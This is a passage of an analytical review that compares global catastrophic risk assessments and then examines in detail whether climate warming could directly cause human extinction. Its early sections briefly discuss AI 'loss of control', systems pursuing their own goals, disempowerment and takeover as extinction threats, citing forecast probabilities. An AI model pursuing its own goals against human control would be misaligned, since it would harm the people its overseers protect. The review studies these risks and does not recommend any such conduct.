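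The Commission arranged the results in a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine are at the top, as the two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100. The 15 "major catastrophic" threats below them each have a gap of more than a billion DALYs. Climate change is one of these, alongside smoking, high blood pressure, air pollution and poor education. Obesity has the largest gap, at 23.1 billion.

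#### What the extinction label rests on

Natalia Kanem, the other chair, said at the launch that the top two threats carried a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". This is a weak claim, since the risk from asteroids is not zero either. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but left them out because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

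The Commission's figures for AI came from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. The Commission therefore endorsed those forecasts prominently but added no new evidence about the probability. The forecasts were four years old when it published them, and the forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Anderson contrasts them with a September 2026 statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, over three times the specialists' figure for extinction by 2100. This is one person's opinion, but it shows that some insiders now give much higher estimates than those the Commission used.

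Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, writes that forecasters collectively put the extinction risk from AI at 10%. Unlike Anderson's figures, this estimate matches neither of the tournament's medians. Cribb also reports that the Commission called its conclusion about the top two threats "tenuous".

The tournament's other results suggest roughly how likely a risk had to be for the Commission to list it. Superforecasters had rated extinction from nuclear war about 17 times as likely as extinction from asteroids, eruptions and other natural events, and the Commission listed nuclear war but none of the natural events. To justify including nuclear war, the Commission cited 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents are good evidence that a nuclear war could start, but they have no bearing on whether anyone would survive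 it.

The Commission's decision to leave out "mirror life" is harder to defend. This is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might have no defence against it. The Commission's reasons were that nobody has made it and that it is too early to quantify the danger. After a talk at Stanford, an audience member told Murray that it belonged on the list. Nobody had made the uncontrollable AI that the Commission worried about either, so the practical difference may be that forecasters had already put a number on the danger from AI.

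#### What counts as malicious AI

Murray's main concern is that someone will use AI to design a lethal and highly contagious pathogen. Biologists often argue that a very deadly disease tends to die out because it kills its hosts before they can infect others. Murray replies that a terrorist would not care whether the pathogen survived in the long run. This only partly answers the objection, because the pathogen would still have to reach everyone before it ran out of hosts.

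The Commission's category also includes attacks on governments and financial systems, and the "loss of control" over AI systems that pursue their own goals. It therefore combines misuse with takeover, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

Murray told his Stanford interviewer that it probably doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would justify taking it seriously. That is reasonable advice for a government deciding whether to act at all, but the tenfold difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal when comparing AI with climate change.

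#### Climate change after 2100

Cribb reports climate change as a third extinction threat, one that could end humanity but not before the 22nd century. This is his wording, not a quotation from the Commission, whose top tier covers only extinction by 2100 and whose modelling ends that year. Such a study could find that climate change is unlikely to kill everyone by 2100, but it could not show what would happen afterwards.

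Murray sounded much less worried in June 2026, four months before publication. He called climate change a serious risk but "not a catastrophic risk of the century". Some young people fear that the world will become too hot for humans to survive or will run out of food, but he said neither seemed possible before 2100.

The Commission's own pyramid does list climate change as a "major catastrophic" threat, but it uses that label for any gap above a billion DALYs. Cribb puts the gap between high and low emissions at 1.89 billion DALYs, nearly four times the toll of COVID-19. Spread evenly over nine billion people, each would lose about eleven weeks of healthy life, though the poorest would actually lose far more and the richest far less. That is a huge amount of suffering, but it is nowhere near the death of even a tenth of humanity, let alone everyone.

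### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The agencies gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, where Willis, Narayanan and colleagues reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards that Congress had chosen (*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024). They gave likelihoods where they thought the evidence allowed it, but did not focus on probabilities.

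| Hazard | Most serious consequence named | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human disempowerment; worse nuclear, pandemic and climate risks | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Large asteroid or comet, about 3 km across | Possible human extinction | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
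| Nuclear war | Possible human extinction through ecological damage | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and less stable ecosystems | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | Widespread illness and death | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for engineered ones | Rising |
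| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, limited on global effects | Steady or falling |

Only two rows, large impacts and nuclear war, mention extinction. Nuclear war is therefore the only hazard that both RAND's summary and the Lancet Commission link to extinction. Willis and colleagues write only that ecological damage from nuclear war "could" result in extinction.

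For AI, the most serious outcome in the summary is disempowerment, but this does not mean RAND ruled out extinction. The team deliberately interpreted existential risk to include lost well-being and failed institutions as well as deaths, so it had less reason to ask whether a world under AI control would still contain people. (RAND researchers took up that question in a separate study, published in 2025.) The team also expected AI to do much of its damage by making other hazards worse. An AI system that helped to start a nuclear war, for example, could contribute to extinction, but the deaths would appear in the row for nuclear war.

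#### How local is climate risk?

*Global existential risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reads more into RAND's entry on climate change than the entry supports. It correctly notes that RAND did not identify climate change as an existential risk, but it also concludes that the risks are local and regional, not global. That conclusion fits RAND's view of 2°C of warming, which the team considered catastrophic in some places but not worldwide. It does not fit warming above 4°C, which the team thought very unlikely but potentially catastrophic. RAND's diagram of the hazards also has separate entries for floods, storms and similar disasters that climate change makes worse, and for crossing the thresholds of key global climate risks. Someone could reasonably regard the first as regional and the second as global.

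#### Collapse and recovery

Willis and colleagues also treat the collapse of civilisation as a possible step towards extinction. Survivors would be unable to deflect an asteroid, as in Rodriguez's indirect route, and might inherit nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens without the institutions that had managed them safely. Willis and colleagues note that scholars poorly understand how a civilisation would recover, if it did.

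The same gap appears in their list of precautions. For nuclear war, it recommends stockpiling food and medicine and making sure that government can continue. For an asteroid impact, it recommends preparing evacuations and making civilisation more resilient. The response and recovery entry for AI is "not applicable", because they considered the possible pathways and outcomes too uncertain. It is much less clear what an emergency agency should store for life after an AI takeover than for a winter without sunlight.

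RAND's ratings of evidence matter as much as its descriptions of danger, because it advised governments to prepare detailed plans for hazards with adequate evidence and to fund research on the others. A government that followed this advice might have a detailed plan for volcanic eruptions and only a research programme for AI, even if its officials believed AI was the greater threat.

### A review of extinction and a report on the Earth system

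In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the academic literature on extinction and uses "existential risk" only for scenarios that relate to it. He considers it implausible that environmental damage would kill everyone directly, and regards AI takeover as the scenario most directly connected to extinction. He also finds deep uncertainty about all human-made risks. His view of AI concerns how directly a takeover could lead to extinction rather than how probable it is, so a takeover could still be very unlikely.

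The Global Challenges Foundation, founded by the financier László Szombatfalvy in 2012, covers five threats in its latest annual report, published in December 2025. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) lists four of them: climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, and AI in military decision-making. The fifth is near-Earth asteroids. The report covers AI only in its military use and has no chapter on AI systems that escape human control.

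In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, Orback presents the five as today's most threatening catastrophic risks to human life. He cites Johan Rockström and Fatima Denton's chapter on Earth system stability for the view that these risks are deeply interconnected, which is close to Kemp's argument that no hazard acts alone. This interconnection also helps to explain the report's emphasis on international cooperation, because states already negotiate on climate, biodiversity and nuclear weapons. The report's attention to ecology is unsurprising, since its authors include members of the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who study the limits of the planet's life-support systems. The report is useful evidence of what such specialists consider urgent, but a list of urgent problems can't show that climate change is more likely than AI to kill everyone.

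### Why the rankings differ

| Assessment | Main question | Climate and ecology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission | How much ill health could policy prevent by 2100? | Climate is a major threat, but outside the extinction tier | In the extinction tier |
| Willis and colleagues | What could set back civilisation worldwide within 30 years? | Very severe warming is unlikely but potentially catastrophic | Could disempower people; likelihood unknown |
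| ÓhÉigeartaigh | What could cause human extinction? | Direct extinction is implausible | Takeover is the scenario most directly tied to extinction |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Which global catastrophic risks threaten human life? | Two of five chapters | Military decision-making only |

An assessment's mandate determines which hazards it can include. Congress chose the six hazards that RAND assessed, and species loss was not one of them. The Lancet Commission's list of 17 threats also omits it. These omissions are weak evidence that ecological breakdown is a minor danger, because neither group ranked it as a separate threat. The Foundation's omission of AI takeover is equally weak evidence that takeover is unlikely.

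The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of risks even when everyone agrees on the facts. If AI killed all eight billion people now alive, and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' probability of 0.4% gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion, less than the Commission's figure for climate change. Using the AI specialists' 3% gives 9.6 billion, five times the figure for climate change but less than half the figure for obesity. This calculation is crude and leaves out AI disasters that people survive, but it shows that extinction need not rank first when only the health of people alive at the time counts. On Parfit's view, which also counts everyone who would never be born, extinction would far outrank everything else on the list at either probability. The Commission avoided choosing between these two ways of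 counting by giving extinction its own tier.

Some thresholds for a global catastrophe are also far below extinction. Under one definition that RAND considered, from a paper submitted to the United Nations, a global catastrophe is any event that causes more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million. Climate change could easily pass this threshold over several decades without making extinction noticeably more likely.

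The assessments are also less independent than they appear. The Lancet Commission took its AI probabilities from the 2022 tournament, and Murray mentions Ord's work as one reason AI was considered. ÓhÉigeartaigh also discusses Ord's estimates, and RAND's review cites both Ord and the tournament. If Ord or the tournament's participants were badly wrong about AI, the error could affect several of these documents. The conclusions about climate have a broader base because they also draw on temperature records and physical models that do not depend on either source.

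RAND's rate for supereruptions implies a chance of about 0.2% over 30 years and 0.5% over 75. The second figure is slightly higher than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, yet the Lancet Commission left out supervolcanoes because they were too unlikely. Ranking them below AI must therefore depend on the judgement that an eruption would probably leave survivors, rather than on how often eruptions occur.

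Choosing an end date is harder for climate change. Murray says that the commissioners debated whether to look as far ahead as 2100, and that the climate specialists insisted on it because carbon dioxide released now will have effects for another two or three hundred years. By that reasoning, even 2100 is too early to stop. People could burn enough fossil fuel this century to cause warming that continues long after the Commission's forecasts end, and RAND's 30-year period would cover even less of it.

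## Whether warming could make the Earth uninhabitable

Warming could directly kill everyone only if it left nowhere on Earth cool enough for people to survive. Famine, war and collapse might kill billions long before that, but those effects are indirect and depend on how societies cope. Whether heat itself could cause extinction depends on how hot the planet could get and how much heat a human body can stand.

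### Where temperatures are heading

In 2024 the world was about 1.3°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows governments' climate policies. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports the annual projections that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published in October 2026: 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. If governments also met their long-term targets for cutting net emissions to zero, warming would stay within 2.1°C, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report.

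Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, explains that UNEP gives the world a 66% chance of staying at or below 2.8°C, so that figure is not a central estimate. UNEP puts the chance of more than 3.4°C at 10%. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. Under those policies, warming would continue after 2100.

UNEP's two probabilities allow a rough estimate of the chances of other amounts of warming. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the central estimate would be about 2.5°C, the chance of more than 4°C would be a little under 2%, and the chance of more than 6°C would be below one in a million. The last figure is very unreliable, because a bell curve assigns very low probabilities to extreme outcomes, whereas the climate could be more sensitive than scientists expect and governments could abandon their current policies.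 Still, reaching 6°C by 2100 would require a large departure from current expectations. Whether warming could reach that level in later centuries depends mostly on how much fossil fuel people continue to burn, which nobody can forecast that far ahead.

### Climate sensitivity

Carbon dioxide has a diminishing effect. An extra hundred parts per million (ppm) traps less heat if the air already contains a lot of the gas, because it is already absorbing most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. As a result, each doubling of the concentration adds roughly the same amount of warming. That amount is the climate sensitivity, *S*. Starting from the pre-industrial concentration of 280 ppm:

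eventual warming = *S* × log₂(CO₂ / 280)

At 1,300 ppm, the concentration of carbon dioxide would have doubled about 2.2 times. A climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling would then give 6.6°C of warming, and 5°C per doubling would give about 11°C.

| CO₂ in the air | Doublings since 280 ppm | Warming if *S* = 2°C | Warming if *S* = 3°C | Warming if *S* = 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 ppm (roughly today) | 0.6 | 1.2°C | 1.9°C | 3.1°C |
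| 560 ppm | 1.0 | 2.0°C | 3.0°C | 5.0°C |
| 840 ppm | 1.6 | 3.2°C | 4.8°C | 7.9°C |
| 1,300 ppm | 2.2 | 4.4°C | 6.6°C | 11.1°C |

These figures are for carbon dioxide alone, and the oceans would take centuries to warm fully. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, gave 3°C as its best estimate of sensitivity and 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range. Hansen and colleagues (2012), in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2*, had earlier estimated 3°C, give or take 1°C, by comparing the last ice age with the warmer period that followed. They thought the true value was probably in the upper half of that range. They also found that sensitivity changes as the planet warms, so the formula may understate the warming at very high concentrations.

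#### Could the air reach 1,300 ppm?

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which contain about 11 billion tonnes of carbon. Every 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon that stay in the air raise the carbon dioxide concentration by 1 ppm, and according to Hansen and colleagues, about 55% of what people have emitted since 1950 has stayed there. At today's rate of emissions, the concentration rises by a little under 3 ppm a year and would reach 1,300 ppm in about 300 years. If the oceans and forests absorbed less, so that two-thirds stayed in the air, it would take about 250 years.

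There is enough fossil fuel to raise carbon dioxide from 430 to 1,300 ppm. This would take around 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and Hansen and colleagues put the world's recoverable reserves and resources at about 15,000 billion. They considered 1,400 ppm feasible, but they illustrated this with emissions growing by 3% a year, as they had since 1950. Growth has since slowed a great deal. Total greenhouse gas emissions have risen by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and were about the same in 2025 as in 2024.

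A concentration of 1,300 ppm this century therefore looks very unlikely. Continuing current emissions would be enough to reach it by 2300, but people would have to keep this up for nearly three more centuries, despite the damage it caused and the availability of cheaper energy sources.

### Tipping points and thawing ground

The formula assumes that the climate responds smoothly, which it may not. A tipping point is a threshold past which a change in part of the Earth system sustains itself. As an ice sheet melts, for instance, its surface sinks into warmer air, so it melts faster. Climate Action Tracker thinks 1.5°C of warming combined with deforestation is enough to cause widespread loss of the Amazon rainforest, parts of which could turn into something like savannah.

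Most tipping points would do their worst damage regionally or by raising sea levels. The ones that release carbon matter most for whether the planet as a whole stays habitable. Permanently frozen ground in the far north contains roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, more than one and a half times as much as the air does now. When the ground thaws, microbes digest the dead plants in it and give off carbon dioxide and methane, which warm the planet and thaw more ground.

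A simple calculation gives a rough upper limit on the warming that thawing ground could add. If the air already held 560 ppm of carbon dioxide, all 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon in the ground escaped at once, and 55% of it stayed in the air, the concentration would rise to about 950 ppm. That would add 2.3°C of warming with a sensitivity of 3°C, or 3.8°C with a sensitivity of 5°C. Any carbon released as methane would cause more warming in the first decades, because methane is a much stronger greenhouse gas, but it turns into carbon dioxide fairly quickly. In reality only part of the carbon would escape, and over a much longer time. Thawing ground could therefore make a bad outcome considerably worse, but it could not raise warming from 3°C to anything like 15°C.

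Some Earth scientists, who renewed their warnings in 2026, are more worried about a chain of such changes. On this "hothouse" trajectory, one tipping point warms the planet enough to trigger the next, and warming continues even after people have cut their emissions. People could lose control of the climate, which would be a disaster, but the warming would be limited because natural stores of carbon are finite and each extra tonne has less effect than the one before. About 56 million years ago, between 4,000 and 7,000 billion tonnes of carbon entered the air over a few thousand years. According to Hansen and colleagues, the planet warmed by 5–6°C.

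Discussions of a hothouse often use the word "runaway", which causes a lot of confusion. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) says in its subtitle that a runaway greenhouse scenario "is still possible", meaning that warming could release extra carbon dioxide from unstable natural stores. Planetary scientists use the term for something much closer to a catastrophe driven by water vapour, which the paper describes as unlikely.

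### The break-up of low clouds

Losing clouds could cause a much larger jump in temperature. Low, flat stratocumulus clouds cover about a fifth of the Earth's surface, mostly over the subtropical oceans, and reflect a lot of sunlight. In 2019 Schneider and colleagues simulated a patch of these clouds in fine detail and found that they broke up when carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 ppm. In the simulation, their loss warmed the subtropics by up to 10°C and the world by about 8°C, on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide itself.

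Salazar and Tziperman (2022) describe how this works in *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model*. The top of a cloud deck cools by sending infrared radiation upwards. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, bringing up moisture from the sea that sustains the cloud. When the air above contains more carbon dioxide and water vapour, it sends more infrared back down, so the cloud top cools less. Eventually the stirring becomes too weak to reach the surface. Without moisture from the sea, the deck breaks up into small, scattered clouds, and the dark ocean underneath absorbs sunlight that the deck used to reflect.

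The change is also hard to undo. In the 2019 simulations, both the cloudy and the clear state were possible at any concentration between about 300 and 1,200 ppm. After the clouds broke up, they returned only once the concentration had fallen far below the level at which they had disappeared.

Salazar and Tziperman tested the idea with a much simpler model, which ran quickly enough for them to switch processes off one at a time. It reproduced the break-up even without some of the feedbacks that Schneider and colleagues had thought essential, which is some evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one simulation. But the threshold depended heavily on two quantities that scientists don't know well. It rose by nearly 2,000 ppm when Salazar and Tziperman made the clouds ten times slower to rain out, and fell by a similar amount when they doubled the efficiency with which the cloud mixes with the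 dry air above it. They caution that their model is too idealised to predict the actual threshold.

Researchers are still working out what makes real cloud decks break up. *Gravity Wave Interactions in the Stratocumulus-Topped Boundary Layer* (2026) studies one possible trigger, atmospheric waves that disturb the decks from outside. It does not test the carbon dioxide threshold, so the 1,200 ppm figure still rests mainly on one detailed set of simulations.

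If that figure is right, a world at 1,300 ppm would be about 14.6°C warmer than before industrialisation, with 6.6°C from the gas and 8°C from the clouds. That is the most extreme warming people could plausibly cause over the next few centuries, and it is far beyond anything humans have experienced.

### The runaway greenhouse

In the strict sense, a runaway greenhouse is warming that reinforces itself until the oceans evaporate. A planet stays at a steady temperature when it sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun. Normally a warmer surface sends out more energy. But warmer air contains more water vapour, which blocks infrared radiation, and in a very hot, wet atmosphere the outgoing energy reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more energy from the sun than this limit, it keeps heating until no liquid water remains.

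Whether warming could make the Earth uninhabitable depends mostly on the strength of the sun. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte and colleagues (2013) used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how much sunlight would trigger a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth. They found a threshold of about 375 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The Earth now receives about 340, so the sun would have to become about 10% brighter, which will take roughly a billion years.

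Hansen and colleagues concluded from simulations that no plausible release of greenhouse gases could cause a runaway of this kind. They point out that Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, had reached the same conclusion from theory. Hansen is among the more alarmed climate scientists, yet his group found that this would hold even if people burned all the coal, oil and gas they could find.

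#### The moist greenhouse

Theory does not rule out a less extreme state called a "moist greenhouse", in which the oceans remain but the planet is extremely hot and its upper atmosphere is wet enough for water to leak slowly into space. Goldblatt and Watson wrote that scientists should treat this as a potential threat until proven otherwise. They cited a 1986 calculation in which a moist greenhouse required more than 10,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, probably more than burning all conventional fossil fuels could produce.

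A later model reached it at a much lower CO2 concentration. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, simulated a planet covered entirely by water. At 770 ppm of CO2, its climate stayed fairly Earth-like. At 1,520 ppm, its clouds trapped more and more heat, and the climate stabilized only after the average surface temperature had passed 57°C. Lowering the concentration to 770 ppm did not restore the earlier climate.

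The oceans would take far longer to disappear than the 10,000 to 100,000 years that Hansen and colleagues estimate rock weathering would need to remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air. But at an average of 57°C people would die within hours, and they could not escape to the poles, which in the simulation were not much cooler than the tropics. Of all the mechanisms that scientists have modelled, such heat is the only one that would kill everyone directly.

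The 1,520 ppm threshold does not apply to the real Earth, however. The simulated planet started about 6°C warmer than ours, and Popp and colleagues state that the Earth would certainly need more carbon dioxide for its climate to become unstable. In another version of their model, two doublings of carbon dioxide cause 6°C of warming. Doubling 1,520 ppm twice suggests a threshold of about 6,000 ppm for the Earth. This fits the results of other researchers who used that version to simulate the Earth and found that the climate was stable at 4,480 ppm but unstable at 8,960 ppm.

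Reaching 6,000 ppm would take about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon if two-thirds of it stayed in the air, which is more than Hansen and colleagues' figure for all recoverable fuel. A threshold just above 4,480 ppm would take about 13,000 billion tonnes, so on the most pessimistic reading there might be enough fuel in the ground. But burning that much at today's rate would take nearly 1,200 years, and over that time the oceans would absorb a much larger share of the carbon. If only a third stayed in the air, the fuel would run out long before the concentration reached the threshold. Popp and colleagues also thought their model reaches the threshold at an unusually low concentration. A simpler model, which they suspected of erring the other way, showed no sudden jump.

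### How much heat a body can stand

Even at rest, a person produces about 100 watts of heat and must shed it to keep a core temperature near 37°C. In hot weather this depends on sweat evaporating, which happens slowly in humid air. To account for humidity, scientists use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. It equals the ordinary temperature when the air is saturated and is lower when the air is drier.

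In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C as the limit of human heat tolerance. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes their threshold as six hours of exposure at that temperature. Even a healthy person sitting still in the shade with plenty of water could not shed heat fast enough and would eventually die. Sherwood and Huber calculated the limit from heat transfer rather than from experiments on people.

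Physiologists have since put volunteers in climate chambers and raised the heat or humidity step by step until their core temperature began to climb without levelling off. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* reports that for people who were barely moving, the wet-bulb temperature at which this happened varied. It was lower in hot, dry air, where the body cannot sweat fast enough to offset the heat. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review, mentions limits of around 30–31°C from some tests with light activity. It argues that such results refine the older limit without contradicting it, since real people wear clothes, move about and don't have ideal airflow.

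The chamber tests find the point at which a person starts to overheat, which is survivable if they then reach a cool room. Some estimates of the survival limit itself are higher than the theoretical wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. *HomoTherm*, which describes a computer model of heat exchange in humans, compared four such models and found that three put the limit above 37°C. These models allow the skin to warm as the body overheats, and warmer skin loses more heat. The theoretical limit may therefore be slightly too low for a healthy person at rest, although it is too high for anyone who has to work outdoors.

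Many people die at much lower temperatures. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C. Most victims of heatwaves are old or ill. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the effects of climate change.

*Diagnosing earth's tipping points* states that "lethal heat" will affect two billion people at 2°C of warming. This means that they will live in places where heat can kill, which is alarming, but most of them will survive it. Heat would threaten extinction only if it killed healthy adults everywhere, including those who can find shelter.

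### Where people could still live

Most of the world is further from the limit than summer temperatures suggest. According to Hansen and colleagues, the most common summer wet-bulb temperature is about 26–27°C and the highest is about 31°C, although weather stations have recorded 35°C in a few exceptional cases. Sherwood and Huber calculated that some part of the Earth would pass 35°C every year after 5–7°C of global warming. If the most humid regions now peak about 4°C below the limit, this implies that their peaks rise by 0.6–0.8°C for every degree of global warming. The table below uses 0.75°C and is only a rough guide.

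| Global warming | Commonest summer wet-bulb temperature | The same in the most humid hot regions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond today's climate | 26–27°C | 31°C |
| 4°C | 29–30°C | 34°C |
| 6°C | 31°C | 35–36°C |
| 10°C | 34°C | 38–39°C |
| 16°C | 38–39°C | 43°C |

At 4°C of warming, wet-bulb temperatures would stay below 35°C in nearly all of the inhabited world. In some later climate models, the Persian Gulf and South Asia pass that threshold in occasional years at 3–4°C of warming, which is less warming than it took in Sherwood and Huber's simpler model. Across the humid tropics, people would often be unable to work outside in the hottest weeks.

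At 6°C of warming, the hottest parts of the Gulf and South Asia would cross the limit every year, and anyone there without a cooled room would be at risk of dying. Peaks that now occur only in the most humid places on Earth would be common. Northern Europe, Canada, most of Russia, southern South America, New Zealand and the world's high plateaus would still have summers that a healthy person could survive without air conditioning.

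Hansen and colleagues conclude that with 10–12°C of warming, much of today's population would be living in places that pass 35°C. Under the stricter chamber limit of about 31°C, only places that now peak below roughly 23.5°C would remain safe. Iceland, northern Scandinavia, Alaska, the southern tip of South America and the Tibetan plateau are normally below that. So a belt of land around the Arctic would remain safe, along with some cool coasts and high ground elsewhere.

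Hansen and colleagues also modelled 16°C of warming, caused by a fivefold increase in carbon dioxide and the methane and nitrous oxide that a hotter world would give off. In the model, land warmed by about 20°C on average and the poles by about 30°C. They called such a planet "practically uninhabitable" and expected the warming to wipe out grain farming almost everywhere it is now practised. The 16°C figure depends on the Earth warming by more than 5°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If it warmed by 3°C per doubling, the same gases would produce about 9°C of warming. But they argue that conditions would be intolerable even if the true sensitivity were considerably lower than their estimate.

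At 16°C of warming, Arctic coasts and high mountains would probably remain survivable for most or all of the year. The high latitudes warm faster than the rest of the planet, so adding 0.75°C per degree of warming would underestimate how hot they become. But most of the extra polar warming comes in winter, when the sea ice has disappeared and the ocean heats the air, while the deadly heat comes in summer. Even in places that crossed the limit, the worst heat would come in spells, and people could shelter in cellars, caves or cooled buildings, or move away for the season.

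Some forecasting studies define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. About four million people, 800 times that number, already live in the Arctic, and others could move there to escape the heat. Most of humanity might still die in such a world, because people would face other dangers besides heat.

### The dispute over direct extinction

John Halstead, who wrote a report on climate change and humanity's long-term future, and the American climate scientist Michael Mann have both concluded that no known warming scenario would make humans extinct. The evidence strongly supports them if they mean extinction by heat. Some land would remain survivable even if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 ppm and low clouds broke up completely. The only modelled climate that would leave no land survivable is the moist greenhouse, which appears to need several times as much carbon dioxide.

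However, Kemp and his co-authors complain that scientists neglect the worst climate outcomes, and the complaint has some merit. Nobody had simulated the carbon dioxide threshold for cloud break-up until 2019, and if the simulation is right, the break-up more than doubles the warming at 1,300 ppm. Standard climate models also tend to fail in the extreme conditions where they are most needed. Hansen and colleagues mention that complex models crash under very strong warming, probably because a formula in them is being used outside its valid range. Leconte and colleagues had to build a special model because ordinary ones were unsuited to hot, wet atmospheres.

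But making the whole planet lethal would take several undiscovered effects as large as the cloud break-up, all adding to the warming. In a world on course for about 3°C of warming, one such effect would bring the total to 11°C, which would be appalling but would leave the far north habitable. The limit on runaway warming is more certain, because it depends on how much sunlight the Earth receives rather than on the details of clouds.

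Direct extinction is also less likely because the extreme concentrations take centuries of heavy emissions to build up, and a civilisation that was losing most of its people to heat would not keep burning coal at the old rate. The danger would be greater if it had already crossed the threshold for losing the clouds, since they might not return for a very long time after emissions stopped. Scientists do not yet know where that threshold lies or how sensitive the climate becomes at 6°C or 10°C. Depending on the answers, billions of people could have to leave their homes, but human extinction is much less likely.

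## Ecological breakdown and the indirect routes from environmental damage to extinction

Heat by itself is very unlikely to kill everyone, so people who think environmental damage could end humanity usually argue it would do so indirectly. On this view, a hotter and biologically poorer world would bring hunger, disease and war, and each would make the others worse until too few people were left to sustain the population, even though much of the planet would still be physically habitable.

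### How one crisis could become many

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for taking this possibility seriously. Climate change contributed to the fall of many earlier societies and to all five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could also strain many countries at once, until their separate problems combined into a worldwide failure. The fourth reason is "latent risk", meaning that damage people could manage in normal times might stop them from recovering after another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

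They compare a combined failure to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when trouble in the American housing market spread to banks around the world. They think a breakdown would be more likely to start in one region and spread than to hit every country at once. Trade lets a country whose own harvest fails buy food elsewhere, but it also makes many countries dependent on a few large exporters.

People's efforts to protect themselves can add to the strain. During a heatwave in India in 2012, heavy use of irrigation and air conditioning helped cause a blackout that left more than 600 million people without electricity. Kareiva and Carranza, in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, use this example to argue that the greatest environmental danger comes from stresses that multiply one another in ways nobody foresaw. However, India restored power within days, so the blackout also shows how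 quickly a large system can recover when the rest of the country still works.

Kemp and colleagues also estimate how many people would live in extreme heat. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. By 2070, about two billion would, in a scenario with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth. The world is 2.8°C warmer by then in that scenario. Under current policies, warming would probably not reach that level before 2100, so two billion is a pessimistic figure for 2070.

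Kemp ends his chapter's discussion of extinction with a story about how it might happen. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI systems needed more energy than anyone expected. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. Smoke from the war chills the Earth and the spraying stops, so when the smoke clears, temperatures rise sharply within decades. A few billion people have survived, but fish stocks are depleted, new diseases are spreading from animals, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors cannot restart the spraying, because earlier generations burned the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. The last human, a Māori woman, dies near Dunedin in New Zealand.

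Kemp presents the story as speculation, and its ending is the weakest part because he barely explains how disease and hunger kill all the billions of people who survive the nuclear war. But the story illustrates his view that the same warming can be survivable or disastrous depending on the society it strikes. His historical example is Caracol, a Maya city that went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of trouble during one, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, when war and inequality had already weakened the city.

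### From failed harvests to nuclear war

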